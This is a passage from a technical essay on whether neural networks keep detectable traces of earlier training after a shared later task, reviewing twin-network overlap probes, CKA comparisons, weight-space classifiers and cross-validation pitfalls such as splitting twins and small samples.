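Ger and Barak ran the A/B→C protocol on ten pairs of twin networks, which they simulated with the ten overlap equations of the erf network. These equations contain no momentum or running averages, so optimizer state could not carry history from one phase to the next.

### Ten pairs and three tasks

For each pair, Ger and Barak drew ten starting overlaps and gave the same ten to both twins. They drew the squared norms uniformly between 0.5 and 2.0, and took the absolute values of draws from a Gaussian, N(0, 0.4), as the cross-overlaps. Because the overlaps are drawn separately, they can form a set that no four real vectors have, such as one where mu² exceeds mm·uu. Anyone repeating the experiment should redraw such sets, because the equations can still be run on them but no longer describe a network.

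One twin in each pair then learned the flip-flop task. It received brief pulses of size 1 and had to hold its output at 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the sign of the last pulse. The other twin learned stimulus integration, which requires an output proportional to the strength of a noisy input, up to a maximum of 1. Both trained for 30,000 epochs, with 128 trials per batch and a learning rate of 0.01, which Ger and Barak divided by five whenever the loss fell below 0.015.

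In the common phase, both twins trained for another 30,000 epochs, now at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. Their task was to copy a teacher network's response to white noise. Ger and Barak set the teacher's seven visible overlaps by hand:

| zm | zu | vm | vu | mu | mm | uu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The teacher's zz, vv and zv have no effect on its output, so they did not need to be chosen. The task does put a lower limit on zz, because a vector z can have the required overlaps with m and u only if its squared norm is at least 4.57. That is more than twice the largest starting value, so common training lengthens z considerably in every network, and a trace in zz can only be in the amount above the limit.

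Ger and Barak recorded the overlaps at the start, after the first task and after the common task. At each checkpoint, they fitted one logistic regression on the seven visible overlaps and another on the three invisible ones, using the 50 random splits into 16 and four networks. A support vector machine, another simple classifier, gave similar results. The first checkpoint is a control because the twins are still identical there, so no sound test should give an accuracy above 50%.

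### The noise level decides what counts as a trace

Ger and Barak plot the accuracies but don't give numbers. When they used the overlaps exactly as computed, the probe could identify the first task from either set, even after the common task. When they added a little Gaussian noise to every overlap, the probe could still identify the first task from the invisible set, but its accuracy on the visible set dropped to chance.

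They attribute the visible set's success without noise to unfinished convergence. Suppose the twins' gap in some visible overlap halves every 1,000 epochs. After 30,000 epochs, about a billionth of the gap remains, which is too small to matter for the output but large enough for a computer's arithmetic to represent. If all the flip-flop networks approach the final value from above and all the integration networks from below, a probe can separate them perfectly. Many people rescale each input to unit variance before fitting a logistic regression, which can make the separation easier by turning a gap of a billionth into a gap of about one.

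A simple case shows how noise sets the threshold. Suppose that some overlap is higher by exactly d in networks with one history than in networks with the other, and that the added noise has standard deviation s. The best rule puts the dividing line halfway between the two values. It classifies a fraction Φ(d/(2s)) of the networks correctly, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For three sizes of gap, this gives:

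| Gap d | No noise | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.125 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 79% |

The two orders of training left a gap of 0.125 in zz in the earlier three-number network. Whether that gap is detectable depends entirely on the noise. Without noise, even a gap of one millionth would be detectable.

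Ger and Barak write their noise as N(0, 0.1), which could mean a standard deviation or a variance of 0.1. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.316, and a gap has to be about three times as large to be equally easy to detect. They report that the results are largely insensitive to the noise level. This can be true only over a middle range, since the visible set works without noise and no set works once the noise is large enough. A plot of accuracy against noise level would show how wide that range is.

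A less arbitrary way to choose the noise level is to base it on measurement error. An overlap is an average over units, so estimating it from a random sample of n units, with entries of order one, gives an error of about 1/√n. Noise of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a sample of about 100 units. Access to all the weights removes the sampling error, but the theory itself is off by about 1/√N in a network of N units, so a gap smaller than that in a visible overlap means little.

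The invisible set also has an advantage in this comparison because its probe has three inputs, while the visible probe has seven, and both learn from only 16 networks. Extra noisy inputs can make it easier for a probe to fit chance patterns in its training data, which lowers its held-out accuracy. Some of the visible set's drop might therefore come from its larger number of inputs. One could check this by fitting the probe on each of the 35 possible sets of three visible overlaps.

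Training longer on task C can distinguish a lasting trace from unfinished convergence, because a gap due to unfinished convergence keeps shrinking instead of leveling off at a nonzero value. This test does not depend on the noise. The common phase in Ger and Barak's runs was short for this purpose, at 30 units of training time (learning rate times epochs) compared with up to 300 for the first phase.

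The three invisible overlaps probably do not contribute equally to the decoding. The twins' gap in vv equals their gap in uu, so noise that hides one should hide the other, and the probe's success would then depend on zz and zv. Fitting the probe on each overlap separately would test this.

### Twenty networks are not fifty samples

The error bars in Ger and Barak's plots show one standard deviation across the 50 splits, not how much the result might change with 20 new networks. Each split tests four networks, so its accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If a probe is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on four independent networks has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Adding splits does not reduce this figure or bring in new networks. Over 50 splits, each of the 20 networks is held out about ten times.

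Dividing the standard deviation by √50 would be worse, because it treats the splits as independent and so understates the error. For a probe at chance, it would give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, whereas the correct figure with 20 independent networks is about 11.

*Cross-validation failure* (2017) demonstrates the problem using a classifier built directly from the rule that generated the data. The classifier learned nothing from the sample, so its true accuracy was fixed, but its measured accuracy still varied between data sets. This happened both with leave-one-out testing and with 50 repeated splits that held out 20% of the data, the same scheme Ger and Barak used. All of that variation came from the small number of test cases. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) likewise found that the uncertainty of repeated cross-validation came mostly from having at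 most 25 distinct samples to test on.

It is more informative to give each network one held-out prediction and count the correct ones. The exact binomial intervals for 20 networks are wide:

| Correct out of 20 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 19 | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 15 | 75% | 51–91% |
| 10 | 50% | 27–73% |

These intervals assume the 20 outcomes are independent. They are only a rough guide, because twins share a starting point and the fitted probes share training data.

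An accuracy near 100% on the invisible set would be convincing even with this few networks. The chance-level result on the visible set is weaker evidence, because 10 correct out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of 70%. Narrowing the interval around 50% to plus or minus 10 points takes about 100 independent networks. Since the overlap equations take far less compute to simulate than full networks, a few hundred pairs should be feasible.

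### Keep both twins on the same side of the split

A random split usually separates twins. If a network is in the held-out group of four, its twin is among the 16 training networks with probability 16/19, or 84%. At the first checkpoint, twins have identical overlaps and opposite labels. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training network would be wrong whenever the twin was in the training group, and right half the time when both twins were held out. Its expected accuracy would be 8%, although the overlaps contain no information about the first task. Separating the twins also pushes the accuracy of logistic regression below 50%, though not as far.

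This bias can persist after training, because twins still share what remains of their common start. For example, uu − vv keeps its starting value, which differs from pair to pair. The bias lowers accuracy, so it can't explain why the probe succeeded on the invisible set. But it could have helped hide a weak trace in the visible set by lowering accuracy to chance.

Holding out whole pairs fixes this. With ten pairs, there are only 45 ways to hold out two, fewer than the 50 random splits, so an experimenter can run all 45. The probe then always gives identical twins the same answer, which is correct for exactly one of them. Accuracy at the first checkpoint is therefore exactly 50%, as it should be for a control.

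*Genotype-matched mapping reveals consistent regional flavour signatures and rhizosphere microbial correlates* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study tea. The researchers grew the same eight cultivars in two regions and tested whether a classifier could tell the regions apart. Each cultivar formed a pair, like twin networks with the same starting point and different histories, and they held out one pair at a time. When they standardized measurements, they computed the means and spreads from the training pairs alone and applied them to the held-out pair, a precaution that a probe on overlaps also needs.

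Pairs also allow a more sensitive test. *Silent Verb Generation During fMRI Reveals Post-Radiotherapy Alterations in Cerebellar–Cerebral Language Regions* (Dalboni da Rocha, Stinnett and colleagues, 2026) compared brain scans taken from 31 patients before and after radiotherapy. A classifier scored both scans from each held-out patient, and the researchers labelled the higher-scoring scan as the later one. This gave 31 outcomes, one per patient, rather than 62.

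This kind of forced choice between twin networks removes much of the variation in starting points, so it is a good test of whether a trace exists. Classifying single networks is harder, but success would mean that someone could work out a network's history without a twin to compare it with.

Keeping pairs together does not prevent every bias. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four runs of an experiment, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The first trial in a run always gives a reading of 10 and the second 20, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so both conditions average 15.

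If we hold out a run in which A came first, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining three runs, so the classifier learns that high readings mean A. It then gets both held-out trials wrong. It also gets both wrong when we hold out any other run, so its accuracy is 0%.

A twin experiment could run into this problem if the experimenter balances a side factor exactly across pairs. Suppose in five pairs the flip-flop twin receives batch sequence 1 and the integration twin receives batch sequence 2, and in the other five pairs the sequences are swapped. Leaving out one pair unbalances the remaining nine. Holding out one pair of each kind together keeps the balance, and giving both twins the same batch sequence removes the factor.

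### Swap the labels to find the true chance level

If the first task left no trace, it would not matter which twin in a pair had the label "flip-flop first". This allows a test that doesn't assume chance accuracy is 50%. The experimenter swaps the two labels within some of the pairs, refits the probe with the same splits, and records the accuracy. Ten pairs allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of swaps, including no swaps. The p-value is the fraction of these combinations that give an accuracy at least as high as the true labels give.

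Swapping the labels in all ten pairs only renames the two classes, so the accuracy stays the same. At least two of the 1,024 combinations therefore match the true result, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The test accounts for any bias from the way the data are split, because that bias affects all combinations alike.

Tong and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning it had a 92% chance of ranking a random sample from one region above a random sample from the other. An exact test using all 256 swaps for their eight pairs gave p = 0.0195, which is good evidence of a difference. However, they caution against treating 0.92 as a stable estimate of how well the classifier would do elsewhere.

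An experimenter can test a single overlap without the probe by checking which twin has the larger value in each pair. If zz were larger in the flip-flop twin in all ten pairs, the two-sided p-value would again be 0.002. It would be 0.02 for nine pairs and 0.11 for eight. Because there are three invisible overlaps, the experimenter should choose one in advance or correct for testing all three.

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on variables that should show no effect, and on simulated data that contains none. For the twins, suitable variables include the final loss on task C and the epoch at which the learning rate dropped. If the probe can identify the first task from the final loss alone, the twins have not converged equally well. If it can identify it from the epoch of the drop, the twins differed in their learning-rate schedule as well as in what they trained on.

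Görgen and colleagues also show that a linear classifier can score above chance when two conditions differ only in how widely their values vary. Successful decoding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the average zz depends on which task came first. A plot of zz for all 20 networks would show whether the averages differ or only the spread.

### One pair of tasks and one teacher

The experiment shows that a trace can remain after a demanding common task under the learning equations, but it does not test whether one would remain in a trained network. Integrating the equations leaves out the effects of finite step size on the weight vectors, departures from the Gaussian assumption, and the weak influence of zz, vv and zv on the output of a finite network. Any of these could add to or erode the trace. A direct test would train networks of, say, 1,000 units from shared starting vectors and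 compute the overlaps from the final weights.

The experiment also does not establish that the nonlinearity caused the trace. Ger and Barak contrast it with their linear A–B–A experiment, in which the overlaps returned. But the vectors in the linear experiment started with nearly equal lengths, whereas the squared norms in the twin experiment ranged from 0.5 to 2.0. Unequal lengths can leave a trace even in a linear network. To separate the two explanations, one could train linear twins with the same unequal lengths on two different filters, and erf twins with equal lengths on the original tasks.

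Besides their use of memory, the first tasks differ in the size of their outputs and inputs. The flip-flop task requires outputs of ±0.5, and integration requires outputs of up to ±1. Ger and Barak give the evidence strengths as ±2, ±8 and ±16, so if the code uses these values as written, the strongest input is 16 times as large as a flip-flop pulse. A probe could succeed because one task drove the units further into saturation, regardless of the task's purpose. That would still be a trace of earlier training, but we would learn little from it about which kind of task came first.

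Several additional comparisons would help to establish what the trace depends on:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Both twins learn flip-flop first, with different random trials | How far twins drift apart without any difference in task |
| Flip-flop with outputs of ±0.5 or ±1 | Whether output size alone leaves a trace |
| Integration with two different input scales | Whether input size alone leaves a trace |
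| Original first tasks, several different teachers | Whether a probe fitted with one final task works with another |
| One twin skips the first task and starts with task C | Whether each first task leaves a trace of its own |

The earlier equation for zz adds up how strongly training pushes the units into or out of saturation. In these comparisons, two first tasks that require similar levels of saturation should therefore leave a smaller gap in zz than flip-flop and integration do. If the gap were just as large, that would be evidence against saturation as the main cause.

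### Match everything except the first task

Twins should differ only in their first task, but they can easily end up with different amounts of training too. Ger and Barak trained both twins for the same number of epochs, but their rule for reducing the learning rate depends on the loss, so the amounts of training may have differed. Suppose one twin's loss fell below 0.015 at epoch 5,000, triggering a single reduction in its learning rate, and the other's never did. The first would have had 100 units of training time and the second 300. Using the same fixed learning-rate schedule for both twins removes this difference.

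Pollanen's study of a language model shows how serious the problem can be. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called β controls the balance between learning these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences. (The standard derivation of DPO treats it as a stronger pull towards the original model, but the comparison below does not depend on who is right.)

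Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, along two paths that ended at the same β. The first path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The second used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen then measured how strongly each model favoured the right answers over wrong ones on small sets of test questions, so that a positive score means a preference for the right answers. The averages over five random seeds were:

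| Test questions | 0.01 only (200 steps) | 0.02, then 0.01 (400 steps) | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | p = 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | p = 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | p = 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that the effect of a high β persists after β comes back down, and stresses that the second path did worse despite twice as many training steps. But the extra steps support that conclusion only if more DPO training improves the scores. If more DPO training damages the model's logic at any β, the second path would do worse because it was longer.

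A run with β = 0.01 for all 400 steps would tell the two explanations apart. If its logic score stayed near +0.29, the early exposure to β = 0.02 would be the likely cause of the drop. If it fell to about −0.12, the length of training would explain the drop without any lasting effect from the higher β.

Optimizer state is a second possible explanation. Pollanen used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and does not say whether the optimizer's running averages were reset when β changed in the second path. Without a reset, at the usual decay rate, the first 200 steps would still account for about 45% of the average of squared gradients at step 400. The control run should therefore also have a break after step 200, with the optimizer handled the same way as in the second path.

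The second path may also have scored lower because it had not finished converging. The final phase lasted 200 steps with four preference pairs per step, so this path had only 800 examples at β = 0.01 in which to recover. Its score might return to normal after 8,000. Measuring both paths at several points in a longer final phase would show whether the gap was closing.

The study also used only five seeds, which limits what it can establish. The difference had the same direction in all five, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0625 for logic. This is the lowest value the test can give with five pairs, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs. The t-test gave a lower p-value, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm that. The scores are also based on only a handful of questions, three of them on logic.

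Pollanen's conclusion may still be right. The study shows that two training procedures ending at the same β can produce models that behave differently, but it does not isolate the earlier β as the cause. It also measured behaviour, whereas Ger and Barak's twin experiment looked for a difference in quantities that do not affect behaviour.

Time can be a confound when a study compares earlier and later states of the same system, as in the A–B–A protocol. Dalboni da Rocha and colleagues had no group of patients scanned twice without radiotherapy. They note that recovery from surgery or repeating the task may have contributed to the differences between the scans.

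Other studies of language models control more of these factors. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) changes only the order of the data and keeps the architecture, optimizer settings and data source the same. *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) compares methods for adapting models of about 134 million weights. Each method starts from the same weights, optimizer averages, random-number state and position in the data, so none of these can explain a difference between methods.

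The main comparisons in *One Model, Two Paths* use two pretrained models and three data orders for each, which gives six matched comparisons per method. The study describes these as repetitions within two parent models, not as six independent pretraining runs. Similarly, a hundred pairs of twins branched from a single pretrained model can show precisely how that model responds to different histories, but not whether another model would respond the same way.

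## Extend the test to ordinary networks

Ger and Barak's probe uses a few overlaps that mean the same thing in every network. Ordinary networks have no equivalent short list. The small image classifier in Mutlu's study has 421,642 weights and biases, and the same weight can play different roles in two copies of the network. Anyone looking for a trace in such a network has to choose what to compare, and some choices discard the trace.

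### Which differences between weights matter

The 128 units in the last hidden layer of Mutlu's network can be put in 128! orders, about 4 × 10²¹⁵, without changing the function. For a layer of d ReLU units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings and d independent scaling factors, which can also vary without changing the function.

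How freely the weights can change without affecting the network's outputs depends on the architecture. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, under certain conditions tanh units allow only reordering and sign flips, while an attention layer allows much more. One can multiply the query matrix of an attention head by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the key matrix. For a head with 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix has 4,096 free entries. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries. A ReLU unit with incoming weight 0 outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other.

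A search for traces should ignore the order of the units but not their scale. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units will learn any new task in the same way, because gradient descent treats all units in a layer alike. Rescaling a unit does affect learning, as the pairs (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) showed, so a unit's scale can hold a trace of earlier training.

Overlaps already have this property, since each is a sum over units, but there are too many of them. The 128-unit layer has 3,136 inputs, a bias and ten outputs, giving 3,147 vectors with one entry per unit. These vectors have 4,953,378 overlaps, about twelve times the number of weights in the layer. The overlaps also wouldn't be enough to predict the output, because the weights of a trained classifier may not follow the Gaussian distribution that Ger and Barak's nonlinear theory assumes.

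### Four ways to make networks comparable

When two networks start from the same weights, each unit begins with the same role in both, but the roles can soon diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a residual network on CIFAR-10 with the same batches and the same random image alterations. The copies stayed identical unless the researchers disturbed one. Slightly changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a loss barrier between the final networks, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between their weights. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. A different first task is a far larger disturbance, and twins trained from scratch undergo it during this sensitive early period.

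Pretrained networks were more stable, but the distance between their weights was a poor guide to how much they had been disturbed. Kwok and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, disturbed one copy near the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and measured the distance between the copies at the end. A disturbance of 0.001% of the initial weight scale led to a distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to a distance of 40.4. Neither case showed a measurable loss barrier.

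A second approach is to align the units by searching for the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. In the CIFAR-10 experiment this did not lower the barriers, so the copies probably differed in function, not just in the order of their units. A third approach is to align the activations by rotating them. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) measured how much of the variation between images in a single feature would recur if they retrained the network with another random seed. For ResNet-18 features on CIFAR-100, that share was 0.003. It rose to 0.813 after they rotated one network's features to match the other's, fitting the rotation on half of the test images and measuring on the rest. Feature 17 in one network is thus almost unrelated to feature 17 in another, although the two networks represent much the same information.

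Some methods go further and convert every network to a standard form, for instance by sorting the units and rescaling each unit's incoming weight vector to the same length. Sorting is harmless for a history test, but equalizing the lengths could delete the trace of earlier training.

Order-free features avoid the matching problem. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes one such method, StatNN, which summarizes a network's weights by their mean, variance and five quantiles. Computing these seven statistics for every weight matrix and bias vector in Mutlu's four-layer network gives 56 numbers. A probe can handle 56 inputs far more easily than 421,642, but the summary discards all information about which weights belong to the same unit. A trace in the relation between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights could therefore disappear.

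### Comparing activations with CKA

The fourth option, which Mutlu chose, is to give both networks the same images and compare their activations. Let X be the table of activations in one network, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y be the same table for the other network. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

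where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly each unit in one network varies together with each unit in the other.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain why CKA doesn't require matching units between networks. It can also be computed by measuring how similar every image is to every other image within each network, then comparing the two tables of similarities. Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same constant leaves CKA unchanged. They argue that a similarity measure should not stay the same under every invertible linear transformation, because such a measure would give the same score to any layer with at least as many units as images, provided its activations have full rank.

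CKA does change when individual units are rescaled. Suppose a layer has two units that vary independently and by equal amounts. Doubling the activity of one and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but CKA between the old and new versions is 5/√34, or 0.86. One minus CKA is then 0.14, about the same as the average in Mutlu's matched pairs. Those pairs also disagreed on some images, so rescaling cannot fully explain how they differ. Still, the size of the score does not measure how far two functions differ. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero for some pairs of networks with the same function.

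CKA can also miss a trace of earlier training. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every image adds nothing to the formula and receives no gradient. As long as its output stays zero, plain gradient descent without weight decay leaves its incoming weights exactly as they were after the earlier tasks. Two networks could differ in many such weights and still have a CKA of 1.

### Mutlu's experiment in full

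Mutlu's network has two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer. Its history score is 1 minus the CKA averaged over the second convolutional layer and the hidden layer, measured on 200 test images of each digit. The first two phases lasted ten epochs each, or roughly 4,700 updates in total. The common phase used 5,000 images of each digit.

Mutlu scored each pair at the first checkpoint where the two networks' accuracies matched. The scores of the 16 matched pairs ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

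| Experiment | Pairs | Common updates | Mean history score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split digits, when matched | 16 of 20 | up to 10,000 | 0.139 | 0.127–0.153 |
| Split digits, all pairs | 20 | 10,000 | 0.153 | 0.144–0.164 |
| Split digits, longer run | 5 | 50,000 | 0.190 | 0.161–0.219 |
| Rotated digits, when matched | 5 of 5 | up to 10,000 | 0.162 | 0.141–0.182 |

The longer run's common phase was more than ten times as long as the history it might have erased. The rise in the score after 10,000 updates was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). None of these networks were trained with weight decay, which quickly removes some kinds of trace, so the traces may not persist under standard training recipes.

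The experiment with rotated digits tests whether the effect depends on splitting the classes. In the main experiment, training a network on only the digits 0 to 4 does nothing to keep its outputs for 5 to 9 usable, which might cause unusual damage. Mutlu therefore ran a version in which task A was all ten digits upright, task B was all ten rotated by 90 degrees, and the common task mixed the two. The score was no lower, so the split is not necessary for the effect.

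Mutlu froze all 20 pairs after 10,000 common updates and trained new output layers on their hidden-layer activations to see whether the networks had lost different information. With 500 labelled images per digit, the average difference in accuracy between the two histories was 0.09 percentage points, and a statistical test supported equivalence within half a point. The paired networks had arranged the information about the digits differently, but a simple classifier could recover it equally well from either, given enough examples.

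Mutlu also replaced the ReLU units with LeakyReLU units, which pass on 1% of a negative input instead of blocking it, so that their incoming weights can still learn. Because some LeakyReLU runs became unstable at the original learning rate of 0.05, Mutlu reran both versions at 0.04. After 10,000 common updates, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.130 for ReLU and 0.131 for LeakyReLU. After 50,000, ReLU scored 0.155 and LeakyReLU 0.115. LeakyReLU scored lower in all five pairs, but the paired t-test gave p = 0.097. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every test image cannot raise the CKA score directly, so if inactive units explain the difference, the effect would have to come from units that are only partly inactive or from how the remaining units compensate.

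### Can the score tell which task came first?

The history score is symmetric in the two networks, so it cannot be used to tell which was trained A→B→C and which B→A→C. Mutlu's training was deterministic, and the members of a pair differed only in their first two phases, so something in those phases must have caused the difference between the networks. That makes the difference a trace of earlier training. But the phases differed in every batch as well as in task order, and perhaps almost any early change would have had a similar effect.

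A control pair with the same task order but different batches would distinguish between these explanations, but Mutlu reports none. The control would require one more network per pair, with the same starting weights, trained on A and then B with the images shuffled differently, and then on the usual common batches. If same-order pairs scored 0.13, task order would explain very little of the 0.139, whereas if they scored 0.03, task order would explain most of it.

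The control score would probably be above zero. Kwok and colleagues compared the activations of their disturbed copies, using an angle computed from CKA, and found larger differences after earlier and larger disturbances. Even copies with no loss barrier between them had somewhat different activations. It is hard to guess how large the effect would be in Mutlu's network, because Kwok and colleagues also found that a shallower, wider network was more stable.

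*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) compared all 24 orders of four motion-forecasting tasks. The choice of first task explained 90% to 99% of the order effect in the main measures, largely because the smallest task was hard to learn from scratch. The order of the remaining tasks affected performance about as much as ordinary variation between training runs.

*When does a network's training history predict its future learning* (2026) has the repetition that Mutlu's study lacks. Twelve networks with different starting weights and batches go through the same sequence of 12 short tasks, then get 400 updates on a common task. The study does this for three types of sequence, such as a few repeated tasks or a new task every time. But it uses only one sequence of each type, so an apparent effect of the type could be an effect of that particular sequence.

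One of Mutlu's results does favour one training order. When the new output layers had only 50 labelled images per digit, they were 0.58 percentage points more accurate on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first (p = 0.027). Averaged over five random starts for the output layers, these networks scored higher than their twins in 15 of the 20 pairs, so guessing that the higher-scoring twin had learned 0 to 4 first would have been right for those 15. This is weak evidence that one can decode the order, because the difference was significant at only one of the four amounts of data that Mutlu tried. The same networks were also slightly more accurate overall (98.60% against 98.48%), so they may just have been better trained.

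Mutlu's 40 networks would allow a better test with CKA. One could hold out each pair in turn and measure how similar its two networks are to the A-first and B-first networks from the other 19 pairs. One would then label one network in the pair A-first and the other B-first, choosing the labeling that gives the higher total similarity to networks with the same history. If task order leaves a consistent mark on the activations, the labels should be correct for clearly more than half of the pairs. CKA can compare networks with different starting weights because it does not need matched units.

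### Recovering a wave's past from a network's weights

A neural field is a small network that stores a single image or physical field by mapping each position to the value there. Sinha and Druga (2026), in *Neural Fields Encode Adaptation Geometry*, fitted neural fields to successive snapshots of a moving wave and decoded the direction of motion from the final weights. Each fit started from the previous fit's final weights with the optimizer reset, so only the weights could carry information forward.

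The wave histories come in pairs that end with the same snapshot, but the wave has opposite velocities at that moment. A classifier that sees only the last snapshot is therefore right exactly half the time. This design is the A/B→C protocol with many short earlier tasks.

A linear probe on the 2,241 weights, compressed to fewer dimensions, identified the direction of the velocity with 68.6% accuracy on 384 held-out pairs, averaged over nine combinations of three data sets and three encoder seeds. The lowest accuracy for any combination was 64.8%. When Sinha and Druga restarted every fit from the common initial weights, accuracy was exactly 50%. The linear probe may have worked without aligning units because the networks were small and each probe compared networks that had started alike.

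The outputs also carried some of the trace. Because each fit was slightly imperfect, a probe on the fields that the networks reproduced reached 55.6% accuracy, even though the original snapshots were identical. The weights were still considerably more informative. Varying the fitting from 25 to 500 steps per snapshot hardly changed the accuracy from the weights, so the trace does not seem to be just a result of stopping early. But even 500 steps is a short common phase compared with Mutlu's 50,000 updates.

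Accuracy was 60.7% after two snapshots, 55.7% after four, 57.7% after eight and 68.6% after the full sixteen. One previous snapshot was thus enough to leave a detectable trace, though accuracy did not rise steadily with the length of the history.

Sinha and Druga also worked out how fast later training should overwrite different changes to the weights. They approximate the network as linear near its current weights and consider directions of weight change that affect the outputs by different amounts. If κ measures the strength of this effect and η is the step size, the fraction of a change that remains after s steps of gradient descent is

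(1 − ηκ)ˢ

After 16 steps, 19% of a change remains if ηκ = 0.1, and 99.8% remains if ηκ = 0.0001. A change that hardly affects the outputs therefore persists, much like a difference in an invisible overlap. In controlled tests on two simulated chemical systems, the predicted and measured rates of forgetting had rank correlations of 0.986 and 0.945.

The experiments do not establish that the useful history lies in these slow directions. Sinha and Druga removed the history from either the slowest or the fastest quarter of the directions, matching the two removals by their effect on the outputs, and tested how well a classifier could still identify the type of physical system from the networks' weights. Removing the slow part hurt the classifier more in only three of nine cases, and five were ties. In related tests, more fitting eventually reduced the useful history. For one of the chemical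 systems, accuracy rose to 69.4% at 200 steps per snapshot and fell to 60.1% at 1,000, even though the networks reproduced the snapshots more accurately.

They also showed directly that a network can return to the same outputs with different weights. They moved its outputs around a small closed loop, always making the smallest weight change that would produce the next output. The outputs returned almost perfectly to their starting values, but the weights did not. Doubling the size of the loop roughly quadrupled the remaining change in the weights, and reversing the loop's direction reversed that change. Both results would be expected if the change came from the Lie bracket that governs the effect of gradient order. Ordinary gradient descent and Adam did not reproduce this pattern, so the experiment proves that such traces are possible but does not show how common they are.

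### Most weight classifiers detect the current task

Many other studies train classifiers on the weights of ordinary networks. *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines this field, weight-space learning, as predicting an attribute of a model directly from its parameters. The attribute usually concerns the network's latest training, which also shapes its current behavior.

*What Linear Probes Miss* uses Model Jungle, a collection of image models that each start from one of four pretrained networks and then train on 50 randomly chosen classes of the 100 in CIFAR-100. The task is to identify those 50 classes from the weights alone. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of data in a model's fine-tuning set. Its tests on the small language model GPT-2 covered checkpoints from 9, 12 and 18 epochs, and the method still worked on models trained well past convergence. Incomplete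 training is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the data WARP recovers are still the data the model learned last.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used a language model, Claude, in place of a trained classifier. Claude received the weights of a network that had learned an Atari game in its prompt and had to name the game without a list of options. It correctly identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts each and Breakout in four out of five, but it did not reliably identify the fourth game. Its correct answers relied on which actions the output layer distinguished and which inputs had unusually large weights. Both reflect what the network currently does, so a network retrained on another game might lose them.

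*An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) gives a classifier all 91,481 weights and biases of each network. A history test with that many inputs would need far more than a few dozen networks, or strong compression fitted only on the networks used to train the classifier.

A collection like Model Jungle could be used to test for traces of earlier training after one more phase of training. An experimenter would train every model on all 100 classes, with the same batches, until their accuracies matched and stopped changing, then try to predict from the weights which 50 classes each model had learned first. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would be the best candidates, because their units are more likely to stay aligned. The experimenter should also run the same predictor on the models' outputs. If it did equally well, the trace would be visible in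 behaviour, and there would be no need to look for it in the weights.

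## Retrain the network and measure how it learns

Two networks with identical outputs can learn a new task at different speeds. In the linear recurrent network, the invisible overlaps make up the matrix G, which converts the slopes of the loss into rates of change of the visible overlaps. An experimenter who can't read a network's weights can therefore learn about the invisible overlaps by training the network on something new and watching its outputs. Ger and Barak call this perturbation-by-learning. They suggest it for neuroscience, where researchers can follow an animal's behaviour as it learns but can rarely measure the strength of its synapses.

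### Identical outputs, different learning curves

The two-weight network y = a·b·x shows how large the effect can be. The weights (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) both give a slope of 0.01, so the two networks respond identically to every input. Suppose both now learn to return their input unchanged, by gradient flow on half the squared difference between a·b and 1:

| Training time | Slope, starting from (0.1, 0.1) | Slope, starting from (1, 0.01) |
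|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The slope changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which starts at 0.02 in the first network and 1.0001 in the second. The first network learns slowly until its weights grow, so its loss plateaus at first.

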